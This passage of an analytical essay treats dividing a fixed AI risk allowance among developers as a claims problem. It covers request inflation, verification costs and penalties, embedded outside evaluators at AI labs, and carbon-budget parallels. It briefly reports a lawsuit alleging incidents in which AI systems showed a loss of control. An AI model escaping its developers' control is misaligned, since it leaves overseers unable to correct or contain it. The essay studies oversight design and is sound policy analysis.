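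AI developers also probably don't have a fixed need in this sense, since a developer with spare allowance can drop a safeguard, train another model or release an existing one more widely. Each extra unit may be worth less as the award grows, but it need not become worthless once the award reaches the developer's true need.

### Developers that always want more

If allowances were tradable, there would be no natural limit on how much developers want, because they could sell any units they couldn't use. Under CEA, Developer 1 could raise its request from 20 to 60. Each of the three developers would then receive 26.7 units, and Developer 1 would have 6.7 to sell.

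Developers 2 and 3 could buy back the 3.3 units each has lost. The same projects might then go ahead with the same hazard as before, but Developer 1 would have been paid for units it never needed. If sales were illegal and Developer 1 had no use for the surplus, those 6.7 units would stay unused and the total hazard would fall to 73.3. The usual argument for a market is that it can move allowance to the projects where it is worth most, but it also ensures that someone uses the units obtained through inflated requests.

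Ertemel draws the same distinction between claimants. Under the uniform rule, someone who already has their ideal amount does not want more, and someone with less can't get more by overstating that amount. When CEA divides money, people prefer a larger award even if it exceeds their true claim, so the rule alone does not stop them from overstating their claims.

Some reward for exaggeration is unavoidable if the authority must hand out the whole allowance. Ertemel's model shows this with only two possible claims. Every claimant can document a low claim, some also have a genuine high claim, and the estate covers all the low claims but not all the high ones. Suppose three developers can each ask for 20 or 60 units and the allowance is 80. If only one asks for 60, the other two can receive at most 20 each, so the one asking for 60 must get at least 40. If it had asked for 20, it would have received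 at most 20. It therefore gains at least 20 units by making the larger request, under any rule that awards as much of the total as requests permit.

CEA keeps the premium at this minimum. The proportional rule gives the developer 48 units instead of 40, so its premium is 28. If one developer already asks for 60, a second that also asks for 60 gains 10 units under CEA and 18.3 under the proportional rule. Ertemel proves that, among rules that treat equals equally, CEA has the smallest possible premium in every such case.

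That result depends on the two-claim model. With the original requests of 20, 60 and 120, Developer 1 gains 6.7 units under CEA by raising its request to 50. It gains nothing under CEL, because CEL gives nothing to requests this small.

### What happens when everyone inflates

If one developer can gain by inflating its claim, the others can respond. Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012) study this kind of interaction as a game in *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems*. Each claimant chooses a claim, up to a limit that is the same for everyone, and a rule divides the estate according to those claims. Claimants want the largest possible award, and their claims need not reflect any true entitlement.

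In a *Nash equilibrium*, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium is in *pure strategies* if each claimant picks one definite claim rather than choosing at random. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that every pure-strategy equilibrium gives equal division if the rule is efficient, treats equals equally and preserves the order of awards. An efficient rule here awards the whole estate if claims exceed it and grants every claim in full otherwise. If the common limit is below an equal share, everyone receives the limit.

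Suppose requests are capped at 120 units and one of three developers receives less than 26.7, an equal share of the 80 available. If it raises its request to 120, nobody can ask for more, so order preservation guarantees it at least as much as anyone else, and therefore at least 26.7. Because it can gain this way, the original requests were not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, every developer must therefore receive at least an equal share, and the total doesn't allow anyone to receive more.

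All four rules meet these conditions, so they all lead to awards of 26.7 units each. An authority's choice between the proportional rule and CEL would therefore make no difference when developers can inflate their requests without being checked. The awards would also ignore true needs. Developer 1 would receive more than the 20 units it planned to use, while Developer 2 would receive less than half of its original request and Developer 3 less than a quarter.

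The rules still differ in how large the requests have to be. Under the proportional rule and CEL, all three developers must ask for the full 120 units, because anyone asking for less could gain by asking for more. Requests of at least 53.3 units are enough under the Talmud rule, and at least 26.7 under CEA.

Without a limit on requests, the proportional rule has no equilibrium, because a developer can always get a larger award by requesting more. The limit is therefore essential, and it must be the same for every developer. Suppose the authority instead set individual limits of 40, 120 and 240 units, perhaps based on each developer's computing capacity. Each developer would request its full limit and the proportional rule would again award 8, 24 and 48 units, so whoever set the limits would in effect have decided the division.

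Ashlagi and colleagues also consider rules that satisfy claims monotonicity but may not preserve the order of awards. With two or three claimants, every equilibrium again gives equal division, but with more than three, some may not. Claims monotonicity only ensures that raising a claim doesn't reduce the claimant's own award, so someone who raises their claim to the limit might still receive less than others. Equal division returns if the rule is also *nonbossy*, which means that claimants cannot change anyone else's award without changing their own. The four rules here all preserve order, so the exception does not affect them.

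The game leaves out tools an authority could use, such as evidence and penalties, and assumes that developers always want more. If their needs are limited, the outcome changes. Suppose their true needs are 20, 60 and 120, the common limit is 120, and developers ask for no more than it takes to meet their needs. A calculation gives the following equilibria.

| Rule | Requests in equilibrium | Awards |
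|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 80, 120, 120 | 20, 30, 30 |
| CEA | 20, 60, 120 | 20, 30, 30 |
| CEL | 110, 120, 120 | 20, 30, 30 |
| Talmud | 40, 120, 120 | 20, 30, 30 |

Developer 1 inflates its request until it receives its 20 units, and the other two ask for as much as they are allowed, so they receive equal awards. Every rule produces the CEA awards, but only CEA does so with honest requests. An authority that adopted the proportional rule to favour large projects would fail to do so in this equilibrium and would also lose the information in the requests.

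### Overbidding at the European Central Bank

From January 1999 to June 2000, the European Central Bank (ECB) lent to commercial banks through weekly tenders that closely resembled the proportional rule with self-set requests. The ECB fixed the interest rate, and each bank stated how much it wanted to borrow. The ECB then chose the total to lend and gave every bank the same fraction of its bid. Banks needed collateral only for the amount they received, so a huge bid cost little as long as that fraction stayed small. Banks could also relend the money at a profit whenever the market rate was higher than the ECB's.

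According to the ECB's tender statistics, banks bid for about €480 billion in the first tender, on 7 January 1999, and received €75 billion, or 16 percent. On 7 June 2000, the ECB again lent €75 billion, but banks bid for about €8.5 trillion and received less than 1 percent. A bank had to bid for about €113 million to borrow €1 million.

Market conditions explain part of the increase. In the spring of 2000, banks expected the ECB to raise interest rates, which made borrowing at the current rate attractive. Proportional rationing pushed bids up further, because each bank had to keep pace with the others' bids to keep its share. Requests for a risk allowance could escalate in the same way if developers expected a tighter limit the following year.

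On 8 June 2000, the ECB announced that it would switch to variable-rate tenders because of severe overbidding. Banks now had to offer an interest rate with each bid, and the ECB filled the bids with the highest rates first. In the first auction, at the end of June, banks bid for about €200 billion and received €99 billion. Overbidding had become expensive because a bank could no longer count on receiving only a small fraction of its bid.

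In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the ECB returned to a fixed rate but met all bids in full against collateral. Banks no longer had a reason to overbid because their bids were not rationed. An authority with a fixed risk allowance cannot promise to meet every request in full.

### Phantom orders in supply chains

Retailers are closer to claimants with limited needs, because they lose money on stock they cannot sell. They still inflate their orders when a manufacturer rations a product in proportion to order size. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how orders surged when Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer. Managers could not tell how much of the increase was real demand and how much came from resellers hoping for a better allocation. Many resellers cancelled their orders once the shortage ended. Excess stock and unnecessary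 capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

This matches the calculation for Developer 2, which had to ask for 63.6 units to obtain the 25 it needed. Hewlett-Packard also used orders to decide how much to produce, so false orders distorted total production as well as how it was divided. A risk authority that took large requests as evidence of demand might likewise set E too high.

Cachon and Lariviere's *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) models a supplier whose retailers privately know how much stock they want. It shows that a broad class of allocation methods leads retailers to order more than they want, while another class leads them to order exactly what they want. It also proves that no method that induces honest ordering maximizes the retailers' total profits. CEA has a similar problem when applied to AI developers, since it awards Developers 2 and 3 the same 30 units even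 if Developer 3's project would produce far greater benefits from each unit.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang recommend that manufacturers allocate scarce products by past sales instead of current orders. General Motors had long done this, and Hewlett-Packard and other companies were adopting it. Under this rule, retailers gain nothing from inflating an order, but they can still compete for future allocations by selling more now. If a risk allowance were divided by past use, a developer could similarly try to raise its future share by creating more hazard this year than its plans require.

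## Making inflated requests costly

An authority that wants to keep dividing the allowance by current requests can make false requests expensive by demanding evidence for every unit and penalising developers for units they don't need. But honest developers must also pay for evidence, and if it costs more than it earns them, they will ask for less than they need. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, a preprint that Yosef Zumer, Erel Segal-Halevi and David Sarne released in November 2026, adds evidence costs and penalties to the claims model and examines which rules keep claimants honest.

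### The cost of true and false units

Every request has a true part, up to the developer's need, and may have a false part beyond it. Each true unit costs p^T to prove and each false unit costs p^F, which is at least as much. If Developer 2 needs 60 units and requests 70, it pays 60p^T + 10p^F, and its payoff is its award minus that cost.

Both rates are measured in units of allowance. If p^F is 2/3, each false unit in a request hurts a developer as much as losing two thirds of a unit of allowance. To set a fine in dollars, the authority would have to know what a unit is worth to each developer. It could avoid this conversion by taking away allowance instead.

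The model also assumes that developers always want a larger award, that their true needs total more than E, and that no request exceeds E. Developer 3 can therefore request only 80 of the 120 units it wants.

Whether honesty pays depends on the rule's *marginal gain*, the extra award a developer gets per extra unit requested. If Developer 2 leaves out one true unit, it saves p^T and loses the marginal gain. If it adds one false unit, it pays p^F and receives the marginal gain. Neither lie pays, in any problem, if

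p^T ≤ the rule's smallest marginal gain, and p^F ≥ its largest.

A bigger lie is a series of small steps, none of which benefits the claimant. If the rates break either condition, a small lie benefits the claimant in at least one problem. Zumer and colleagues therefore prove that honesty is a best response in every problem exactly when both conditions hold. Their proof covers all *piecewise smooth* rules, under which each award varies continuously with the claimant's own request and has a definite slope except at a few kinks. All the rules in the next table qualify.

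| Rule | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Rates that keep claimants honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 1 | p^T = 0 and p^F ≥ 1 |
| CEA | 0 | 1 | p^T = 0 and p^F ≥ 1 |
| CEL, three or more claimants | 0 | 1 − 1/N | p^T = 0 and p^F ≥ 1 − 1/N |
| TAL-1/N | 1/N | 1 − 1/N | p^T ≤ 1/N and p^F ≥ 1 − 1/N |

TAL-1/N is the member of the TAL family with θ = 1/N, where N is the number of claimants. The other three rules fail if honest proof costs anything.

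### How serious the failures are

Under the proportional rule, the gain from requesting one more unit can approach 0 or 1 but reaches them only in the limit. If one developer requests all 80 units and the others together request 1, the developer's last unit adds about 0.01 to its award. If the developer requests 2 and the others together request 79, its last unit adds about 0.96. An authority that sets its rates before seeing the requests has to allow for both cases.

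The problem is much milder when requests are similar in size. With requests of 20, 60 and 80, the marginal gains are about 0.44, 0.31 and 0.25, so any p^T up to 0.25 and any p^F of at least 0.44 would keep all three developers honest.

Under CEA, the three developers receive 20, 30 and 30. Developer 3 gets nothing for its last 50 units, so it will not pay to prove them. If Developers 2 and 3 both cut their requests to 30, the awards stay the same and, at p^T = 0.1, the total cost of proof falls from 16 units to 8. CEA therefore fails the test of literal honesty here, but the understated requests do not change the division. The developers do have to predict the ceiling, because if Developer 2 guesses too low and requests 25, it gets only 25.

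CEL awards 0, 30 and 50, so Developer 1 would pay to prove 20 units and receive none. It does better to request nothing, which again leaves the other awards unchanged. The ordinary Talmud rule has the same weakness when there are at least three claimants. If all three developers request 80 units, each receives 26.7, and any one of them could cut its request to 53.3 and still receive 26.7.

### The widest possible range

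No piecewise smooth rule can keep claimants honest over a wider range of rates than TAL-1/N. The proof needs only two cases, each with three identical requests.

Suppose first that all three developers request 80 units. They share 80 units, so at least one gets no more than 26.7. That developer would have received nothing if it had requested nothing, so it gained on average at most a third of a unit for each unit it requested. The smallest marginal gain therefore can't exceed 1/3.

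Now suppose that all three request 40 units. At least one must get 26.7 or more, which averages at least two thirds of a unit per unit requested, so the largest marginal gain is at least 2/3. The other two requests already equal the allowance, so any request from this claimant creates a shortage, as the model requires. With N claimants, the lower bound on the largest marginal gain is 1/N if each requests E, and 1 − 1/N if each requests E/(N − 1).

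TAL-1/N reaches both bounds because of where it switches formulas. Rules in the TAL family stop rewarding the biggest claimants for larger requests when E is less than θC. If no request exceeds E, then C is at most N × E, so C/N never exceeds E and this never happens under TAL-1/N. Each developer receives either 1/N of its request, for a marginal gain of 1/N, or its request minus a loss equal to that of at least one other developer. If k developers bear that equal loss, each has a marginal gain of 1 − 1/k. For N = 2, TAL-1/N is the contested garment rule, the only rule with the widest range. Zumer and colleagues leave open whether any rule outside the TAL family matches TAL-1/N for three or more claimants.

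With requests of 20, 60 and 80, TAL-1/3 gives Developer 1 a third of its request, or 6.7 units. Developers 2 and 3 each receive 33.3 units less than they requested, or 26.7 and 46.7. If Developer 2 adds 10 false units to its request, its award rises by 5, but it pays at least 6.7. If it leaves out 10 true units, its award falls by 5 and it saves at most 3.3.

This result depends on the limit on requests. If Developer 3 could request 120 units, TAL-1/3 would award the three developers 6.7, 20 and 53.3 units. Developer 3 would gain nothing from the units it requested beyond 93.3, so it would have no reason to prove them.

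### More developers

The range narrows as the number of developers grows.

| Developers | Highest p^T | Lowest p^F | Ratio of lowest p^F to highest p^T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9 |

With ten developers, proving a true unit may cost at most a tenth of what a unit of allowance is worth, while a false unit must cost at least nine tenths. This is hard to arrange if the same process examines both, because stricter evidence requirements make lies more costly but also add work for honest applicants. If p^T rises in proportion to p^F, ten developers stay honest only if a true unit costs no more than a ninth as much as a false one.

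The dependence on N can also make awards inconsistent when the number of claimants changes. If Developer 3 leaves with its 46.7 units, TAL-1/N becomes the contested garment rule for the two remaining developers and divides the other 33.3 units into 10 and 23.3 instead of 6.7 and 26.7. The authority can preserve consistency by keeping θ at 1/3 and the limit on requests at 80 until it has settled every case.

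Developers can also gain by splitting their requests. If Developer 3 files two requests for 60 units each through subsidiaries, instead of one for 80, there are four claimants and θ falls to 1/4. Each subsidiary gets 25 units, so Developer 3 gains 3.3 units in total. Its true need is 120 units, so both requests could be honest.

### Who pays for honesty

Honest developers still bear the cost of proof. At p^T = 1/3, proving 160 units of need costs the equivalent of 53.3 units of allowance, two thirds of the value of the 80 units being divided. If each of the three developers needed 80 units, proof would consume the whole value. Zumer and colleagues show that TAL-1/N keeps this loss as low as possible while still keeping requests honest, because p^T rises with p^F and TAL-1/N works with the lowest possible p^F.

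In a court, most of the money spent on proving claims is a loss to the creditors. But some of the money a developer spends on evidence about risk would improve safety, since a team that has to document a hazard may find a way to reduce it. A public authority also has more reason than a court to pay for the examination. If it covered all the costs of honest proof, p^T would be zero, and the proportional rule and CEA would keep developers honest as long as p^F was at least 1.

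A p^F of 1 may be necessary anyway, because the allowance might cover everyone's true needs, which the model assumes it cannot. With true needs of 20, 25 and 20, Developer 2 could gain 15 false units under any rule. A p^F of 2/3 would offset only 10 of those units, whereas a p^F of 1 would offset all 15. TAL-1/N's tolerance of lower penalties is therefore less useful to an AI authority than its tolerance of costly proof.

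### Safety cases and outside evaluators

For AI developers, the evidence would probably take the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a request of 60 units would have to show that the project creates no more than 60 units of hazard and that reasonable safeguards could not reduce that hazard further. The second requirement is unusual, since no existing document establishes how much risk a project needs.

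Existing reviews give some idea of the work involved. In 2026, METR examined the part of an Anthropic risk report that covers catastrophic risk from models automating research and development. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence it drew on: five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. This evidence concerned only one section on one kind of risk, and the section did not have to justify a number of units.

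An auditor of risk requests would also need access throughout development, not just evidence about the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before release, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

Companies have begun to grant such access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it withholds model architecture and customer data. It can also require narrow redactions,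 which METR may challenge in public.

In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by Transluce, one of the four, described a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations. Another, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months under "scoped rules of access" (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

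These arrangements could help with checking requests, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that they are voluntary and that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see. Reuters reports that the companies also choose their own evaluators. An authority dividing an allowance would need the power to require audits and appoint the auditors, because a developer could otherwise lower its own p^F by picking a lenient auditor.

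The evaluators don't impose penalties either. The closest current equivalent is a lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Such a suit responds to past events, whereas the penalty in the model applies to the request itself, even if the project never causes harm.

p^T includes only costs that grow with the size of the request. If a developer has to prepare a safety case anyway, and arguing for 60 units takes no more work than arguing for 50, p^T is close to zero. Disclosure may add more to p^T than paperwork does. Reuters describes disputes over information relevant to a model's risks that the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. A developer that could prove its claim to the last 10 units only by revealing a training method might prefer to go without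 them.

### Uncertain and limited penalties

In the model, every false unit is certain to incur the penalty p^F. Real audits miss some false units, so the penalty has to be larger. If auditors detect a false unit one time in five, a penalty of 3.3 units per detected false unit gives an expected penalty of about 2/3 of a unit per false unit.

Suppose the authority instead takes away the whole award of any developer it catches. Proof costs aside, the temptation under TAL-1/3 is greatest for the developer with the least to lose:

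| | Honest award | Award after requesting 80 | Detection rate needed to deter this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 6.7 | 30 | 78 percent |
| Developer 2 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 27 percent |

Forfeiture works reasonably well against Developer 2 but poorly against Developer 1, which risks only 6.7 units for a chance at 30. To deter small claimants, the authority would need fines or the power to exclude a developer from later rounds. It would also have to audit before developers used their awards.

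Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study a related problem in which several agents compete for one prize and the winner faces only a limited penalty for a false claim. With few agents, the best mechanism gives the prize to the highest claim but restricts how high or low claims can go. With many agents, it draws the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and some of those below. Both designs reduce what an extreme claim can win, which helps when penalties can't rise. A lower limit on risk requests would work the same way.

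Penalties also may not be proportional to the lie. Regulators often overlook small discrepancies and punish large ones severely. Suppose the penalty for d false units is 0.05d². Developer 2 gains half a unit per false unit under TAL-1/3, so it does best by adding 5 false units, which gain it 2.5 units and bring a penalty of 1.25. If the penalty starts near zero, a developer always benefits from some padding under this rule, because each extra false unit gains it at least a third of a unit.

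A fixed cost can instead deter a developer from applying at all. If every application costs the equivalent of 8 units to prepare, whatever the size of the request, Developer 1 will not apply for an award of 6.7. Zumer and colleagues list fixed fees, and penalties that grow faster than the amount of the overstatement, among the cases they leave for future work.

### Honest mistakes

The model assumes that each developer knows its true need and that the authority can establish it. In practice, a developer may request 60 units in good faith, but auditors may conclude that it needed only 50. If the authority treats the difference as false, the developer is penalized for those 10 units as though it had lied.

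Developers would adjust their requests to this danger. Suppose Developer 2 believes that auditors will put its need somewhere between 50 and 70 units, with every value equally likely. Under TAL-1/3, each unit it requests in that range earns half a unit. With p^T = 0.1 and p^F = 2/3, it does best to request about 64 units. There is a 71 percent chance that the auditors' figure will be lower than that, and the expected loss from requesting any more units would exceed the gain. If the authority raises p^F to 2, the best request falls to about 54. Neither request equals the developer's best estimate of 60.

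Heavier penalties can lead developers to make requests that are too low instead of honest. This is worse when dividing risk than when dividing money, because a developer that understates its hazard to avoid a penalty may receive a small award, run its project as planned and create more risk than the authority permitted.

The authority could allow a margin of error, but developers would learn to use it. With a margin of 10 units, Developers 1 and 2 could safely request 30 and 70, while Developer 3, already at the limit of 80, could not request more. Under TAL-1/3, the three would then receive 10, 30 and 40, so Developer 3 would lose 6.7 units.

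Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, study people who report their own performance to an organiser that wants to check as few reports as possible. They find the problem much harder when the checks are noisy. Their remedy uses proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters most for stating what they believe. For AI, this would mean asking Developer 2 for a probability distribution over its hazard and scoring it against the audit, so that an honest forecast with wide error bars would not count as a lie. But catastrophes are rare, so auditors would have few outcomes to score against, and the score would depend heavily on their own estimate.

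### Deciding whom to audit

Auditing every developer is expensive, but some mechanisms need far fewer checks. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers a principal with one indivisible good to give to one of several agents. Each agent wants the good, and only that agent knows how much the principal would benefit from giving it to them. The principal cannot charge the agents money but can pay to check an agent's report, and a check always reveals the truth.

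The best mechanism favours one agent and sets a threshold. Each agent's net value is the value it reports minus the cost of checking that report. If every other agent's net value is below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the good without a check. Otherwise, the principal checks the agent with the highest net value and gives it the good if its report is true. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that every optimal mechanism is essentially of this kind or a random choice among several such mechanisms.

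Suppose the authority can license only one project, which would use all 80 units. It favours Developer 1, sets a threshold of 60 and pays 5 for a check. If Developers 2 and 3 report public benefits of 70 and 90, their values net of the checking cost are 65 and 85, so the authority checks Developer 3. If they report 50 and 60, both net values fall below the threshold and Developer 1 gets the licence unchecked. Developers 2 and 3 can't win by exaggerating, because they must pass a check to win. Developer 1 has no reason to exaggerate either, because its report matters only if a rival's net value passes the threshold, and then Developer 1 must also pass a check to win.

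This needs at most one audit, but it gives up equal treatment of equals, because Developer 1 can beat a rival with an identical project just by being the favourite. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that an agent is more likely to be the favourite if it is hard to check, since favouring it saves that effort. An AI authority that chose its favourite this way would favour the most opaque developer and give the others a reason to become opaque too.

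The mechanism is fairly robust to what developers know about each other. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019) show in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* that mechanisms in which honest reporting is the best strategy on average are equivalent, in this setting, to mechanisms in which it is the best strategy whatever the others report. But the result covers one indivisible prize and does not show how to audit requests for shares of 80 units.

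Developers could also report on one another. In *Feasible implementation of taxation methods*, Dagan, Volij and Serrano (1999) study a planner that wants to apply a tax rule without knowing anyone's income. Taxation is mathematically a claims problem, with incomes as the claims and after-tax incomes as the awards. In one of their mechanisms, each taxpayer reports everybody's income. If the taxpayers all know each other's incomes, the mechanism can implement any tax rule, even if groups coordinate their reports.

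If the same were possible for risk, the authority could choose its rule on grounds of fairness and rely on the reporting mechanism to keep requests honest. Rival laboratories may know something about each other's plans, but probably not enough to state how much hazard remains after safeguards. A more basic obstacle is that the tax model assumes partial verification, which, as Zumer and colleagues note, prevents people from overstating their income. Developers asking for risk are tempted to overstate, so the authority would first need its own way to prevent overstatement.

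## Evidence from carbon budgets and experiments

Climate economists' work on carbon budgets is the closest existing parallel to a risk allowance, although it avoids the problem of false requests by using forecasts as claims. A *carbon budget* is the total carbon dioxide the world can emit over a stated period if it accepts a certain chance of exceeding a temperature limit, usually 2 °C of warming. As with E, someone has to choose the acceptable chance before there is a total to divide, and the claimants together want more than that total.

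### Three divisions of the carbon budget

*The global carbon budget* (Giménez-Gómez, Teixidó-Figueras and Vilella, 2016) was an early treatment of the carbon budget as a claims problem. The work continued in *The allocation of CO2 emissions as a claims problem* (Duro, Giménez-Gómez and Vilella, 2018), a working paper that a journal published in 2020, and in *Allocating remaining carbon budgets and mitigation costs* (Duro, Giménez-Gómez and colleagues, 2022). The budgets and claims below are in gigatonnes (Gt), or billions of tonnes, of carbon dioxide.

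| | 2016 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2000–2050 | 2000–2050 | 2018–2050 |
| Budget | 745, 1,000 or 1,440 | 745, 1,000 or 1,440 | 1,170 |
| Claimants | Four world regions | Five world regions | Five world regions |
| Source of claims | A fuel-intensive emissions scenario | Mainly two intermediate scenarios | One intermediate scenario |
| Sum of claims | 2,736 | 1,853 or 1,951 | 1,264 |
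| Rules compared | The four main rules | The four main rules and three others | Proportional, CEA and α_min |
| Preferred rule | Talmud | CEA or α_min | α_min, or a version adjusted for economic cost |

In the first two studies, a budget of 1,440 Gt has a 50 percent chance of exceeding 2 °C, and a budget of 1,000 Gt has a 25 percent chance. Both studies treat 745 Gt as free of risk. The 2022 paper gives no probability for its budget.

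For the claims, Giménez-Gómez and colleagues chose the most carbon-intensive scenario available, on the assumption that countries would claim as much as they could. With a budget of 1,000 Gt, the four rules give these awards:

| Region | Claim | Proportional | CEA | CEL | Talmud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reforming economies, mainly in Eastern Europe | 300 | 110 | 250 | 0 | 150 |
| Africa and Latin America | 619 | 226 | 250 | 140 | 283 |
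| OECD members as of 1990 | 768 | 281 | 250 | 290 | 283 |
| Asia | 1,049 | 383 | 250 | 570 | 283 |

The rule also determines who bears the cuts needed for a safer budget. Cutting the total from 1,440 to 1,000 Gt halves the chance of exceeding the limit. Under the Talmud rule, Asia bears 313 of the 440 Gt cut, compared with 169 under the proportional rule. A claimant's view of how much risk is acceptable may therefore depend on the division rule. The same could happen with AI. If E falls from 140 to 80 units, Developer 3 bears 55 of the 60 units cut under the Talmud rule and 36 under the proportional rule.

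### How the axioms led to the Talmud rule

Giménez-Gómez and colleagues chose seven axioms they considered suitable for climate negotiations: equal treatment of equals, anonymity, order preservation, self-duality, claims truncation invariance, consistency and *minimal rights first*. Anonymity means a claimant's name does not matter. *Minimal rights first* means the awards stay the same if everyone receives their minimal right before the rule divides the rest. Of the four main rules, only the Talmud rule satisfies all seven axioms.

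The Talmud rule is the only rule that satisfies equal treatment, truncation invariance, minimal rights first and bilateral consistency. Suppose Developers 2 and 3 request 60 and 120 units from a total of 80. Developer 3's minimal right is 20 units, and Developer 2's is zero. Once Developer 3 has its 20, the unmet requests are 60 and 100, with 60 units left. Truncation invariance allows the authority to lower the request of 100 to 60. The two requests are now equal, so equal treatment gives each developer 30 more units. The awards are 30 and 50, as under the contested garment rule, and bilateral consistency extends the result to larger groups.

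The theorem is sound, but one argument for applying it to the climate is not. Giménez-Gómez and colleagues defend consistency partly by saying that it makes awards immune to splitting. They argue that if the OECD became two claimants, its total award and everyone else's would stay the same. Consistency does not imply this, and the Talmud rule lacks this property. If the OECD split into two equal claimants when the budget was 1,000 Gt, each half would receive 192 Gt. The OECD's total would rise from 283 to 384 Gt, while Asia's award and that of Africa and Latin America would each fall from 283 to 233 Gt. This mistake would matter more for AI, because an AI authority would find it hard to identify every subsidiary, whereas climate negotiators can usually tell which country belongs to which region.

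### Why later work preferred other rules

Duro and colleagues began with twelve axioms instead of seven. They added random arrival, α_min and an adjusted proportional rule to the four main rules. The adjusted rule awards minimal rights first and divides the rest proportionally. In their comparison, all seven rules satisfy ten of the twelve axioms. Requiring the other two, composition down and composition up, excludes the Talmud rule, random arrival and the adjusted proportional rule.

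The 2018 list omits self-duality, truncation invariance, minimal rights first and consistency. If Duro and colleagues had kept the axioms from 2016, the theorem would again have selected the Talmud rule, whatever rules they added to the comparison. The preferred rule therefore changed because they decided that awards should not depend on whether the budget changes in one step or two, even if that means giving up other properties, and not because of new evidence about the climate.

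Four rules remained: proportional, CEA, CEL and α_min. Duro and colleagues considered CEL impractical and ethically implausible because it can leave whole regions with nothing. They then tested the stability of each division and required the awards to be less unequal than actual emissions in 2010, which had a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality between 0 and 1) of 0.34. With 1,000 Gt and one of the intermediate scenarios, the coefficient was 0.22 for CEA, 0.27 for α_min and 0.41 for the proportional rule, so only CEA and α_min met the inequality requirement.

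This test favours CEA because no rule that preserves the order of awards can produce a more equal division. It also compares regions rather than people. CEA gives Asia and the OECD 299 Gt each, although Asia has far more inhabitants. Duro and colleagues caution that equal awards may not be desirable when regions differ so much in population.

The stability test also adds little. Duro and colleagues define stability by the variation in an index of bargaining power, but the figures in the working paper match the variation in the awards themselves, so the test measures inequality a second time.

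They suggest that, of the two remaining rules, α_min may be easier to negotiate because Asia would give up less under it. In the same example, it awards Asia 357 Gt instead of 299, while the three smallest claimants still receive between 78 and 100 percent of their claims. But α_min is not consistent. If Latin America, the smallest claimant, left with its award and the rule were reapplied to the others, the Middle East and Africa would gain 17 Gt at the expense of the OECD and Asia. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also note that α_min coincides with CEA when there are only two claimants, so it would offer no compromise if the world negotiated as two blocs.

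The size of the shortage can matter more than the choice of rule. In the most decarbonised scenario, the five regions claim 1,446 Gt, only 6 Gt more than the largest budget, and Asia receives between 575 and 580 Gt under all seven rules. With the intermediate claims and a 1,000 Gt budget, its award ranges from 299 to 591 Gt. If an AI authority could persuade developers to adopt better safeguards before they filed their claims, the claims might likewise be small enough that the choice of rule would matter much less.

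### Counting the economic cost

In 2022, Duro and colleagues estimated how much gross domestic product (GDP) each region would lose under each award, based on the relationship between emissions and GDP in data for 2000–2017. By their estimates, proportional division would cost the two smallest claimants 12 to 16 percent of GDP but Asia 4 percent. CEA would cost Asia 9 percent, the OECD 1 percent and the other three regions nothing.

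Duro and colleagues then adjusted the three rules to divide GDP instead of emissions. The adjusted proportional rule is meant to leave every region with the same fraction of the GDP it would have if its claim were met in full. Their preferred hybrid guarantees a minimum GDP and divides what remains proportionally. It gives the OECD 94 percent of its claim and Asia 84 percent, while the other three regions receive almost everything they claimed.

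They call these rules cost-efficient, but adding up their regional figures gives a different ranking. Ordinary CEA has the smallest total loss, about 4.1 percent of GDP. The loss is 5.5 percent under the preferred hybrid, 6.7 percent under ordinary α_min and 7.2 percent under the proportional rule. The argument for the hybrid is therefore that large emitters might accept how it shares costs, rather than that it keeps total costs low. All these figures assume that a past correlation between emissions and GDP would hold under a strict limit.

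The 2022 calculations also illustrate a problem with yearly limits. The awards add up to about 1,144 Gt instead of 1,170, apparently because the rules divide each year's budget separately and regions cannot claim more than they need in the early years. Applied to the whole period at once, CEA would give the OECD its full claim of 359 Gt instead of 354, and Asia 486 Gt instead of 465. An AI authority would face the same choice if developers wanted to carry unused units into the following year. Refusing would lower the total hazard but give developers a reason to use up their units before the year ends.

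### Forecasts instead of requests

No region filed a claim in any of these studies. Giménez-Gómez and colleagues count countries' freedom to set their own claims among the main advantages of their approach, and compare it to the national pledges under the Paris climate agreement. But the regions in their study cannot adjust their claims in response to the rule. If they could, the reforming economies could raise their Talmud award from 150 to 250 Gt by claiming 500 Gt instead of 300, with 1,000 Gt available. Duro and colleagues say that they leave out strategic behaviour. The carbon studies therefore do not test whether claimants inflate their requests, unlike the evidence from bank tenders and supply chains.

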